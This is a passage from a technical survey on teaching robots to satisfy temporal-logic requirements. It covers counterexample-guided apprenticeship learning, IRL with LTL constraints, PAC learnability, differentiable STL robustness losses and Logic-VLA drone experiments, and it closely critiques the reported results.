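An ordinary discounted reward for success can't replace either of them. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on the move that completes the task, a two-move route that works 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A five-move route that always works is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66, so the robot takes the riskier route. Raising γ to 0.99 fixes this case, but how high γ must be depends on the environment. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that when the transition probabilities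 are unknown, no translation of "reach the goal" or "stay safe" into discounted rewards can ensure that nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the requirement.

### Learning from counterexamples

Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, added a constraint to apprenticeship learning, an older form of IRL. Apprenticeship learning compares policies by their expected features, the average discounted total of each feature that a policy collects. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has length at most 1, two policies whose expected features are within ε of each other differ in value by at most ε. By matching the expert's expected features closely, the learner can therefore do about as well as the expert without finding the expert's reward.

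The safety requirement is a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can put a limit on a probability. One example is "the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most 20%". A probabilistic model checker, a program that computes such probabilities from a transition model, tests each policy in a loop:

1. Start with a safe policy, even a useless one such as staying in the first cell. Compute another policy by ordinary apprenticeship learning.
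2. Use the model checker to compute the new policy's probability of entering an unsafe state.
3. If the probability is within the limit, stop if the policy's expected features are within ε of the expert's. Otherwise, store the policy as safe.
4. If the probability is over the limit, generate a counterexample, a smallest set of trajectories into unsafe states whose combined probability exceeds the limit.
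5. Choose new feature weights that put the expert ahead of the stored safe policies and the safe policies ahead of the counterexamples. Compute the best policy for these weights and return to step 2.

For example, if the limit is 20% and the most likely trajectories into unsafe cells have probabilities of 9%, 7%, 5% and 2%, the first three form a counterexample because their probabilities add up to 21%. These trajectories give the learner examples of failure, which experts rarely demonstrate.

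In step 5, the program multiplies the expert's lead over the safe policies by k, a number between 0 and 1, and the safe policies' lead over the counterexamples by 1 − k. After finding a safe policy, it resets k to 1, which means pure imitation. After finding an unsafe one, it moves k halfway towards the last value that produced a safe policy, or towards zero if there has been none. If k gets very close to the value it is moving towards without producing a safe policy, the program returns the stored policy closest to the expert.

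Zhou and Li prove that the loop ends with a policy that meets the limit and is at least as close to the expert as the starting policy. In the worst case, the loop returns the starting policy, so a policy that keeps the robot in its first cell can satisfy the guarantee.

The first test used an eight-by-eight grid where each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. The expert's policy had a 24.6% probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations entered one, presumably because they were selected from the expert's successful runs. Since the demonstrations didn't show the danger, ordinary apprenticeship learning found the goal but treated the unsafe cells like any others, and its policy had an 82.6% probability of entering one. Adding counterexamples reduced this to 19.0% with a limit of 20%, and to 4.2%, far below the expert's 24.6%, with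 a limit of 5%.

Zhou and Li also tested the method on cart-pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, and on MountainCar. The cart is unsafe if it is too far off centre while the pole leans more than 20° to the same side. The car is unsafe if it goes too fast near either edge. More steps are better for the cart, but the car should take as few as possible and fails if it needs more than 66.

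| Limit on unsafe probability | Cart: unsafe | Cart: steps balanced | Car: unsafe | Car: steps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | Fails |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | Fails |

Zhou and Li treated the dynamics as unknown and built an MDP from sampled data. The model checker computed the unsafe probabilities in the table from this MDP, while the step counts come from the simulator itself. Zhou and Li don't report how often the policies were unsafe in the simulator, so the table shows only that the policies met the limits in the approximate model.

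### Task-guided IRL with partial information

Both the 2017 method and the counterexample loop assume that the robot knows which state it is in. The 2022 method of Djeumou and colleagues drops this assumption. The robot instead receives an observation, such as "walls to the east and west", which several states may share. The expert may see more than the robot does.

The method looks for a reward and a policy that meet three conditions:

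- **Feature matching.** The policy's expected features equal the average in the demonstrations.
- **Maximum causal entropy.** Among the policies that match, the learner takes the most random one, as measured by the discounted sum of −log π(a | s) along the run. A choice between two equally likely actions adds 0.69 before discounting, and a certain choice adds nothing. This keeps the learner from preferring an action without evidence. "Causal" means that the measure takes each choice given only what has happened so far, not what happens later.
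- **Task satisfaction.** The policy satisfies an LTL formula with probability at least λ.

Exact matching may be impossible, especially if the expert sees more than the robot does, so the program adjusts the reward weights gradually. It computes the best policy for the current weights, then raises the weights of features that the expert collected more of than the policy did and lowers the weights of features that the expert collected less of.

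Computing the policy is the hard part, because the robot has to act the same way in states it can't tell apart. Let N(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and N(s, a) the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a there. Total reward is a weighted sum of the N(s, a), and the entropy is a concave function of the counts, so a solver could easily maximise their sum without this constraint. The constraint requires N(s, a) = N(s) × π(a | s), with π depending only on the observation, and the product of two unknowns makes the problem nonconvex.

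The program therefore replaces the product with a linear approximation around its previous solution. Suppose the previous policy visits a state 10 times and takes a certain action half the time, so the product is 5. If the new policy visits the state 12 times and takes the action with probability 0.6, the exact product is 7.2 and the approximation is 10 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 7.0. The error is the product of the two changes, 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. To keep this error small, the program limits how far each action probability can move in one step.

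After each approximation, a verification step computes how often the new policy would actually visit each state and what it would score. If the score has improved, the program keeps the policy and allows larger steps. Otherwise, it returns to the previous policy and tries smaller steps. This finds a policy that is better than those nearby, but not necessarily the best overall.

### The maze and larger models

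The main test was a maze of 14 cells in which the robot slips with probability 0.1. It has to reach the exit quickly and avoid two bad cells, but it senses only the adjacent walls, so six corridor cells look identical. The formula, "always not bad", had to hold with a probability of at least 0.9. It doesn't require the robot to leave the maze, so the robot has to learn that goal from the demonstrations.

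Djeumou and colleagues compared learning from an expert who saw the whole state with learning from one who had only the robot's observations. Without the formula, memoryless policies earned 57% less when they learned from the better-informed expert, and policies with ten memory states earned 18% less. With the formula, the choice of expert barely affected performance. The reward included a feature for bad cells in every case, so the learner could have inferred a penalty for them without the formula.

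The formula also improved the total reward with 5, 10 and 15 demonstrations from an expert who saw no more than the robot, both for memoryless policies and for policies with five memory states.

Djeumou and colleagues report in their supplement that the benefit varied across the other tests. In Avoid, the robot has to reach an exit without being noticed by two patrols. Without a formula, it stayed put until a patrol came near and lost points as time passed. When it was required to satisfy "not detected until exit" with a probability of at least 0.98, it learned the task. In Intercept, where the robot has to catch another player, the formula made no difference. The researchers attribute this partly to reward features that already expressed the requirement, but Avoid also had features for reaching the exit and for being detected, so this can't be the whole explanation.

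Djeumou and colleagues compared their policy computation with SARSOP, an established solver for partially observable problems, with a time limit of an hour:

| Model | States | Their method (seconds) | SARSOP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 550 | 12.2 | 0.05 |
| Intercept, with slipping | 1,321 | 13.2 | 81.2 |
| Avoid, without slipping | 2,241 | 34.7 | 9.2 |
| Avoid, with slipping | 2,241 | 14.6 | 210.5 |
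| Evade, with slipping | 2,081 | 26.3 | 3,600 (limit) |
| Large Avoid | 19,797 | 3,503 | No policy |
| Large Evade | 36,361 | 3,600 (limit) | No policy |

According to the supplement, SARSOP is at least a hundred times slower on the large problems it can solve, but only Evade shows a gap that large. The method's clearest advantage is that it finds a policy at all for the two largest models. These times are for computing one policy from a given reward, which learning repeats after every change to the weights.

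The 2023 extension allows any differentiable reward function, including a neural network, although its experiments used weighted sums of features. One test used a wheeled robot in a simulated village, modelled with 3,350 states. A person steered the robot to a waypoint ten times, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel, but often crossed gravel. The formula "not gravel until goal" had to hold with a probability of at least 0.9. The robot was then tested from starting positions that differed from those in the demonstrations. It avoided gravel, joined the demonstrated routes and followed them when it had learned with the formula, but drove over gravel when it had learned without it.

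Djeumou and colleagues report a 294% difference in total reward, although they credit the gain to the learner without the formula, presumably by mistake. The scoring also favoured the formula, because they set the "true" reward to −30 for gravel and −2 for grass. They add that the formula does not necessarily make the robot reach the goal, but it does under the standard definition of "until", which they use.

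### What the guarantee rests on

The program of Djeumou and colleagues can return a policy that misses the required level. To ensure that each approximate problem has a solution, they replace the constraint with

Pr(formula) + Γ ≥ λ,

where the slack variable Γ ≥ 0 makes up any shortfall at a cost of 10Γ. If λ is 0.9, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.8 pays a penalty of 1, and the program prefers it if it gains more than 1 in reward and entropy. Below the required level, the constraint therefore works like a bonus with a weight of 10.

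The verification step can still accept a policy whose satisfaction probability is below 0.9, because it includes the same penalty in the score and keeps any policy whose total score improves. To enforce the minimum, someone has to compute the final policy's satisfaction probability and reject the policy if it is too low. Djeumou and colleagues report the rewards their policies earned but not these probabilities. The counterexample loop is stricter because it stores only policies that have passed the model checker.

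Even an exact check depends on the accuracy of the transition model. Suppose a robot has to pass ten cells next to red, with a 1% chance in the model of slipping into red at each one. Its calculated probability of getting through is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so it passes a check that requires 0.9. If the real chance of slipping is 2%, the probability is only about 0.82. The labels matter just as much. If a gravel cell is labelled as grass, the model checker will count driving over it as success.

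Requirements without a time limit are especially sensitive to small changes in transition probabilities. If a robot has to stay next to red forever, raising its slip probability per step from 0 to 0.001 turns certain success into certain failure. Over 100 steps, the same change lowers the probability of success only from 1 to 0.90. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, identify this sensitivity as the reason that learning to satisfy such requirements takes some knowledge of the transition probabilities.

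### Which formulas a robot can learn to satisfy by trial

If nobody knows the transition probabilities, the robot can estimate them by trying actions. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ, the learner has to find a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trials can depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it has to be enough for every environment of that size.

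Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it.

Their counterexample amounts to a door with two levers. One opens the door and the other locks it forever, but both usually jam, and each pull works only with probability p. The formula is "eventually open". The best policy keeps pulling the right lever and succeeds with probability 1. Until one of the levers has worked, though, the learner can only guess which is which. The number of trials N therefore has to satisfy

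N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is 161 pulls if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The learner doesn't know p, so no fixed number of pulls is enough.

A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has only ten pulls and p is 0.001, even the best policy opens the door just 1% of the time, so choosing the wrong lever lowers the chance of opening the door by at most 0.01. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the learner will see a lever work after a reasonable number of trials.

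When a run satisfies a co-safe formula, finitely many steps are enough to show it, but for most such formulas no fixed number of steps is enough for every run.

| Formula | Co-safe | PAC-learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Next room | Yes | Yes |
| Not red until goal | Yes | No |
| Not red until goal, within 25 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Always not red | No | No |
| Not red for 64 steps | Yes | Yes |

The theorem doesn't affect the 2017 method or that of Djeumou and colleagues, since both assume a known transition model. But if a robot had to learn the model by trial and error, neither the 2017 task nor "always not bad" in the maze would be PAC-learnable. Zhou and Li's requirements all have a step limit, so a PAC guarantee is possible, but Zhou and Li don't give one for the models they built from samples.

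One way around the theorem is to know more about the environment. Perez and colleagues give a PAC algorithm that works for all LTL formulas but needs a bound on how long a run takes to settle into its long-term behaviour. The algorithm treats any action it has rarely tried as leading to success, which makes the robot explore. A designer who knows only the smallest transition probability can still calculate a bound, but it can be enormous: about 54 billion steps for nine states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

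Another option is to give up on knowing when learning is complete. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), the learner assumes that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and shrinks ε and δ at the same rate. With probability 1, it eventually produces only optimal policies. But the stage at which this happens depends on the unknown environment, so the learner can't detect when it has reached that stage.

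A robot that learns by trial may also violate the formula while it learns. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, reduce such violations by keeping a probability distribution over possible transition models and accounting for this uncertainty when planning.

The impossibility result applies to learners that have only the formula and their own trials. In the two-lever example, one demonstration would show the robot which lever to pull, if the robot trusts that the expert wants the door open. But at a door the expert never visited, the robot would still have to guess.

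## Training continuous robot motion with a temporal-logic loss

Grids suit robots that choose among a few moves. An arm that pours or reaches moves through a continuum of positions, and its designer often wants to adjust the shape of a single movement. A program can improve a movement in small steps if it can calculate how each step affects how well the movement satisfies the formula. A true-or-false result doesn't help much, because most small adjustments don't change it.

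### Measuring satisfaction with a number

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies the temporal operators to measured quantities. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, as in "the distance to the obstacle is at least 0.25". Its operators can have time limits, as in "eventually, within ten seconds".

Robustness measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates an STL formula. For a single comparison, it is the margin to the threshold. Suppose a robot's distance to an obstacle is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at three moments, and the required clearance is 0.25. The margins are 0.25, 0.05 and −0.05. "Always clear" must hold at every moment, so its robustness is the minimum margin, −0.05. "Eventually clear" needs to hold at only one moment, so its robustness is the maximum, 0.25. "And" takes a minimum, "or" takes a maximum and "not"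 reverses the sign.

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. As Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) point out in *GradSTL*, a score of zero does not show which is the case, because the formula and its negation then have the same score.

"Until" combines both operations. In its standard form, the robustness of "φ until ψ" at time t is

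max over t′ of min( ρ(ψ, t′), min over t″ of ρ(φ, t″) ),

where t′ runs over the allowed times for ψ, and t″ runs from t up to but not including t′. The program tries every moment at which ψ might come true, takes the worst margin up to that point and keeps the best result. Here is "clear until goal" for the same robot:

| | Moment 0 | Moment 1 | Moment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance margin | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
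| Goal margin | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score if the goal counts here | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The robustness is 0.05, so the robot satisfies the formula. It is too close to the obstacle at moment 2, but by then it has reached the goal. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version in which φ must still hold when ψ comes true. Under that version the robustness is −0.05, so the same movement violates the formula.

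### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

Gradient descent needs to know how the score responds to a change at each moment. An exact minimum responds only to the worst moment, and its gradient jumps when a different moment becomes the worst. Most methods therefore use a soft minimum,

softmin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −κ ln( exp(−x₁/κ) + … + exp(−xₙ/κ) ),

where κ is a small positive number that sets the amount of smoothing. The soft maximum is the same expression with both minus signs removed in front of κ and x. For the three clearance margins and κ = 0.1, the soft minimum is −0.085 instead of −0.05. The worst moment gets 71% of the gradient and the middle one 26%. With κ = 0.005, the result is almost exactly −0.05, and practically the whole gradient goes to the worst moment.

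The soft minimum is never higher than the true minimum, so any error it introduces is cautious. The soft maximum, however, can exceed the true maximum by as much as κ ln n. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal at some time but stays 0.01 outside it at all 100 recorded moments. The exact robustness is −0.01. With κ = 0.005, smoothing adds 0.005 × ln 100, or about 0.023, and the score becomes +0.013, which wrongly indicates success.

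Damera and colleagues found this error in a simulation of an arm that hands a part to a person. The arm cut through a zone reserved for the person before picking up the part, so the exact robustness was −0.05, but the smoothed value was +0.023. Smoothing also weakened the correction in long tasks. After leaving the zone, the arm waited just outside it, and those harmless moments took up a growing share of the gradient. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share for moments inside the zone fell from 0.22 to 0.04.

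The replacement score gives no weight to moments whose margins are far enough from the worst one, and it never exceeds the exact robustness. It kept the whole gradient on the violation at every length tested. With it, the optimiser found a movement that satisfied the formula after a median of one or two updates, compared with 4.5 to 19.5 for a corrected form of the usual smoothing. However, the score can be well below the exact robustness, so a solver may reject movements that satisfy the formula by a small margin.

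### A movement curve with two losses

In 2020, Innes and Ramamoorthy trained a neural network with a smoothed score of this kind. They wrote their rules in LTL but measured violations with numbers, as in STL. Their loss is zero when a comparison holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation. The three clearance margins above give losses of 0, 0 and 0.05. Because a higher loss means a larger violation, "always" now takes the soft maximum and "eventually" the soft minimum, with κ = 0.005.

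The network doesn't output positions directly. It sets the parameters of a dynamic movement primitive, a curve that follows an equation for a damped spring:

acceleration = α(β(goal − position) − velocity) + push.

The spring pulls the robot towards the goal and the damping slows it down. The push is a weighted sum of overlapping bumps that bends the path and fades with time, so the movement still settles at the goal. The network takes the start, the goal and the positions of nearby objects, and returns the weights of the bumps.

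The network still produces a curve for a layout that no expert demonstrated, and the program can measure how badly that curve violates the formula.

The training loss is

imitation error + η × violation,

where the imitation error is the average squared distance between matching points on the learned and demonstrated curves. The 2017 method of Wen and colleagues has the same structure, but with the probability of satisfying the formula in place of the size of the violation. Innes and Ramamoorthy don't need transition probabilities, since the equation determines the whole curve. They do assume that the robot can follow it.

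### Changing a single demonstration

The planar experiments used random smooth curves of 100 points in a square with sides of length 1. Each rule was an addition to the demonstration:

- **Avoid:** always keep a squared distance of at least 0.1 from an object, which is a distance of about 0.32.
- **Patrol:** eventually visit each of two objects.
- **Steady:** always keep the vertical coordinate between 0.25 and 0.75.
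- **Slow:** never exceed a speed of 0.015.

The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, with η = 1.

| Rule | Violation, no formula | Violation, with formula | Imitation error, no formula | Imitation error, with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 0.0695 | 0.0003 | 0.0046 | 0.0127 |
| Patrol | 0.1257 | 0.0228 | 0.0035 | 0.0228 |
| Steady | 0.0272 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
| Slow | 0.0098 | 0.0090 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |

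The violation almost disappeared only for "avoid" and "steady", although Innes and Ramamoorthy write that it did so in all cases. For "patrol", 18% of the original violation remained, and for "slow", 92%. In their example for "slow", the learned curve stays near the demonstration but cuts a corner, which brings neighbouring points closer together.

They also tried the method on a PR-2, a two-armed robot. For a pouring task, the violation fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038, although the robot met the rule in a way they had not expected. For a reaching task with an added obstacle and stop, it fell from 0.1143 to 0.0104.

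### Searching for violations near the training inputs

A network that satisfies a rule for its training layouts may break it when an obstacle moves slightly. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore added an adversary, a search for nearby inputs that cause a violation. For each training example, the program

1. picks a random input that differs from the example by less than 0.01 in every coordinate,
2. changes this input in ten small steps so that the resulting curve comes closer to breaking the rule, always staying within the 0.01 limit,
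3. updates the network to reduce the violation for the changed input, along with the imitation error.

If an obstacle is at (0.40, 0.40), for example, the adversary can place it anywhere between 0.39 and 0.41 along each axis. The search minimises the loss of the negated rule. Apart from smoothing, this loss reaches zero as soon as the rule is broken, so the search looks for any input that breaks the rule, not necessarily the one that breaks it worst.

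For each rule, they trained the network on 100 demonstrations and measured the average violation on 20 unseen inputs:

| Training | Avoid | Patrol | Steady | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formula | 0.0605 | 0.1390 | 0.0286 | 0.0089 |
| Formula on training inputs | 0.0272 | 0.0413 | 0.0022 | 0.0070 |
| Formula and adversary | 0.0192 | 0.0369 | 0.0002 | 0.0069 |

Most of the improvement came from the formula. The adversary made a large difference only for "steady", where the violation fell by another factor of 11. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that few points in the training data crossed the boundaries, so the network had little to learn from without the adversary's search. For "slow", neither the formula nor the adversary helped much.

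The network without the formula could not do well, because the demonstrations broke the added rules. The experiment therefore tests whether a formula can override the expert's demonstrations. Wen and colleagues instead studied the case where the expert satisfied the formula but left parts of the map unvisited.

The adversary's search also covered only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the possible layouts. Each layout consists of ten numbers: two coordinates each for the start, the goal and three objects. The search areas around 100 examples are boxes with sides of 0.02. The unseen inputs almost certainly lay outside all of these boxes, so violations were lower there because the network generalised. Innes and Ramamoorthy did not test random changes without a search, so part of the gain may also come from the random change in the first step.

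The test inputs came from the same generator as the training inputs, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on other kinds of layout, such as a larger workspace or more obstacles. Some test layouts may also have been impossible to solve. If the objects were spread evenly over the square, the start would lie too close to the obstacle in about 23% of layouts, and no curve from there could satisfy "avoid".

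### What a loss above zero means

Innes and Ramamoorthy prove that, as the smoothing vanishes, a loss of zero implies that the rule is satisfied. None of the average losses in their tables is zero, and they don't report how many curves satisfied the rules. On "avoid", a curve's loss without smoothing can't exceed 0.1, the value for a path through the middle of the obstacle. The average of 0.0192 could therefore mean that at least four of the 20 curves broke the rule, if smoothing added nothing to it, or that none did, if smoothing accounts for all of it.

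The published figures aren't enough to determine which it was. With 100 points and κ = 0.005, the printed formula gives "always" a loss of at least 0.005 × ln 100, about 0.023, even for a perfect curve. The reported losses of 0.0003 and 0.0002 are far lower, so the program must have used a different calculation or a different κ.

Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, found other differences between the original paper and its code. The code had no loss for "until", although the paper defines one. That definition is also weaker than the standard one, because a robot can satisfy it by staying clear forever without reaching the goal. They wrote a new loss in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, proved that it agrees with the logic in the limit as smoothing goes to zero, and generated the training code from it.

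In a repeat of the planar tests, the curve for "avoid" satisfied its rule with an average loss of 0.0239, close to what smoothing alone would produce. The curve for a new "until" rule violated that rule by crossing a line slightly too early, yet its average loss was lower, at 0.0207. A small loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a curve satisfies the formula, and checking this requires evaluating the formula exactly.

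For a rule that combined an obstacle, a target and a height limit, the learned curve clipped the obstacle and missed the target when the weight η was 1. With η raised to 4, the curve avoided the obstacle and came closer to the target. As with the bonus in the 2017 method, the designer has to find a suitable weight by trial.

### Violations between the recorded points

Even an exact evaluation covers only the moments when the program samples the curve. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) optimised a path of 50 points that had to avoid a disc of radius 0.1. Without a speed limit, the path jumped across the disc between two points, and the obstacle loss was zero because no point lay inside the disc.

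They added limits on speed and acceleration, which produced a wide arc around the disc. But their speed limit allows steps of up to 0.15, and a straight step of that length can still cut 0.034 into the disc even when both of its endpoints lie outside. A designer can prevent this by sampling more often or by enlarging the obstacle in the formula.

The way a path is represented also affects its shape, and can favour a motion that the formula doesn't require. Chevallier and colleagues wanted a path with two loops, but gave the program a simplified formula that also allowed other orders of visiting four points. A path stored as a list of points could satisfy this formula without making the loops, because the requirement to eventually reach a target moves individual points in the list. A movement primitive consistently produced both loops, because changing one of its weights bends a whole stretch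 of the path.

Later work applies the approach to more complex tasks. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) represents objects by their outlines instead of single points, so a rule can require one object to be inside another or to the left of it. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses differentiable robustness to guide a larger generative model.

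Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BT-TL-DMPs*, used recorded hand movements to teach a real robot to lay a breakfast table and serve tea. When they adapt a movement to a new rule, they keep the push (forcing term) in the spring equation, rather than the positions, close to the demonstration. In their simulations, this gave a more natural path around an obstacle. They report that the robot satisfied all the rules but give no success rates. Their objective, as printed, minimises robustness, which would train the robot to break the rules, so a minus sign is probably missing.

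### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

Robustness can also measure the quality of the expert's recordings. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, use it to learn from a mixture of good and bad demonstrations. The designer writes several formulas and states which depend on which. In their grid tests, always avoiding obstacles is a hard requirement, while reaching the goal and doing so quickly are soft requirements.

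Each formula gets a weight equal to the number of formulas minus the number it depends on, here 3, 2 and 1. A softmax turns these into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The score of a demonstration is the weighted sum of its robustness values. The program then builds a reward:

- If a demonstration satisfies the hard requirements, its score becomes a reward that increases along the route towards the goal.
- If it violates a hard requirement, only the offending states receive its score, which should be negative.
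- The program ranks the demonstrations by score, multiplies each one's rewards by its rank and adds them up.

The sum makes sense only if the robustness values are on similar scales. Suppose a demonstration on a five-by-five grid passes through an obstacle on its way to the opposite corner. Its robustness is −1 cell for avoiding obstacles and 1 cell for reaching the goal. For speed, the printed formula is "eventually, the time is at most the shortest possible time", which every demonstration satisfies at time 0, with a robustness of 8 steps. The weighted total is −0.665 + 0.245 + 0.720 = 0.30, so the robot would earn a reward for entering the obstacle. Using the tanh function to limit each value to between −1 and 1 changes the total to −0.23. Puranic and colleagues mention this option, and a follow-up, *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022), treats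 such normalisation as necessary.

The ranking leaves the reward of unvisited states at zero. The formulas still guide the robot in those states while it learns by trial. The program adds the robustness of the run so far to the reward and ends the run as soon as the robot breaks a hard requirement. Puranic and colleagues compare the added reward to potential shaping, which doesn't change the best policy because its terms cancel from one step to the next. The robustness values add up instead. A robot that stays two cells away from every obstacle gains 1 at each step, so it may collect more reward by delaying its arrival at the goal.

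The experiments used grids of up to ten by ten cells, MountainCar, and FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses ice with holes in it. The demonstrations came from people clicking on cells or from policies trained by reinforcement learning. In FrozenLake, the robot also learned to reach the goal after the holes had moved, though it had to explore each new map first.

The comparison was with maximum causal entropy IRL, which received only optimal demonstrations:

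| Environment | Demonstrations, IRL | Demonstrations, STL ranking | Seconds, IRL | Seconds, STL ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 70 | 3 | 3.77 | 2.62 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 150 | 5 | 6.81 | 2.74 |
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | 150 | 4 | 3.96 | 2.81 |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | 800 | 5 | 13.18 | 3.11 |
| MountainCar | 10–20 | 2–3 | over 60 | 2.95 |

On a grid with two goals, IRL failed to learn a suitable reward even from 300 demonstrations, partly because its reward did not depend on which goals had already been visited. Puranic and colleagues avoid the problem by learning a separate policy for each leg and trying the goals in every order. This is manageable for two goals, but six goals have 720 possible orders.

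The learner with formulas needed far fewer demonstrations than IRL, but it also started with more information. Its formulas specified where the goal was and that obstacles were forbidden, while IRL had to infer both from successful routes. The results show that a few formulas can replace many demonstrations, but it is unclear how much the ranking contributed because Puranic and colleagues did not test a learner that had the formulas and no demonstrations.

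## Adding formal requirements to pre-trained robot policies

In 2017, Wen and colleagues fitted five weights for one map and one formula. In 2026, a robot's policy is often a large neural network that has already learned many tasks from thousands of demonstrations, and the formula may not be known until the robot is deployed. Retraining the network for every new rule would be slow and expensive, so recent methods try to make one network respond to whatever formula it is given.

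A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. A diffusion policy is a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a short series of actions remains. The two categories overlap because VLAs such as π₀.₅ generate actions by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion.

### Logic-VLA: the formula as an extra input

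In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained π₀.₅ further to accept an STL formula alongside the written instruction. For example, the instruction may tell a drone to circle a table, while the formula requires it to return to base before a deadline.

The network receives the formula as a graph with one node for each operator and each comparison. For example, "Always, from step 0 to step 50, x is at least 2" has two nodes. One holds "always" and the times 0 and 50, and the other holds "at least", the signal x and the threshold 2. An arrow runs from the comparison to the operator that applies to it. A graph network passes information along the arrows, averages over the nodes and converts the result into a few tokens, which join the image and instruction tokens.

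Before attaching this encoder to the policy, Wang and colleagues trained it to help predict a trajectory's robustness, the margin by which the trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. Good predictions depend on the formula's thresholds, time limits and operators, so the encoding has to preserve them.

The training examples came from flights recorded without a formula in mind. A program generated random formulas, and a monitor checked whether the flights satisfied them. A drone that climbs to three metres satisfies "eventually at least two metres high" and violates "always below two metres", so the same recording can be a good example for one formula and a bad one for another.

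Training then had two stages. In the first, the network imitated flights that satisfied the formula it was given. In the second, it learned from pairs of flights, one satisfying and one violating the same formula, with the same task, the same environment and nearby starting positions. Let L⁺ and L⁻ be the network's errors in reproducing the satisfying and the violating flight, and let L₀⁺ and L₀⁻ be the errors of a frozen copy from the end of the first stage. Training pushes the quantity

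β[(L₀⁺ − L⁺) − (L₀⁻ − L⁻)]

towards a fixed positive target, where β sets the scale.

Suppose both errors start at 0.50. If the error falls to 0.45 on the satisfying flight and rises to 0.60 on the violating one, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The bracket is also 0.15 if the errors rise to 0.60 and 0.75, even though the network has then become worse at reproducing both flights. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty that applies whenever the error on the satisfying flight exceeds that of the frozen copy.

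The second stage uses only the camera images from the satisfying flight, even when it evaluates the violating actions. The network learns which actions to prefer along that flight, but these pairs contain no examples of how to get back from places that only the violating flight reached.

### The drone experiments

The simulation had ten warehouses and six tasks, each requiring the drone to reach several regions in order. Wang and colleagues collected 3,000 collision-free trajectories and recorded images from an onboard camera and a room camera. They obtained 8,886 satisfying examples and 13,494 matched pairs from 1,224 formulas. The drone carried out 40 actions, or four seconds of flight, before the network processed new images.

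The policy was tested on formulas from training, on formulas with familiar structures but new thresholds and times, and on formulas with new structures. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of flights that satisfied the formula, followed by the percentage that completed the task.

| Method | Formulas from training | New thresholds and times | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no formula | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
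| Imitation only | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
| Maximising robustness | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| Maximising robustness, double weight | 78.8 / 45.0 | 72.1 / 47.4 | 81.8 / 42.0 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

Logic-VLA satisfied 82.0% of formulas both from training and with new structures, but the new structures were easier to satisfy by accident, so the equal rates don't show that it generalised perfectly. Even the base policy satisfied 56.8% of the formulas with new structures. Logic-VLA removed 69% of the base policy's violations on formulas from training, 58% on new structures and 50% on new thresholds and times. The new structures also came from only three of the 90 templates.

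The formulas were simpler than the motivating examples. Every comparison involved one of the drone's own coordinates, so no formula required the network to find a table or another object in the images.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many flights both satisfied the formula and completed the task. For formulas from training, the separate rates were 82.0% and 89.0%, so the share of flights that did both could be anywhere from 71% to 82%.

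### Why maximising robustness hurt the task

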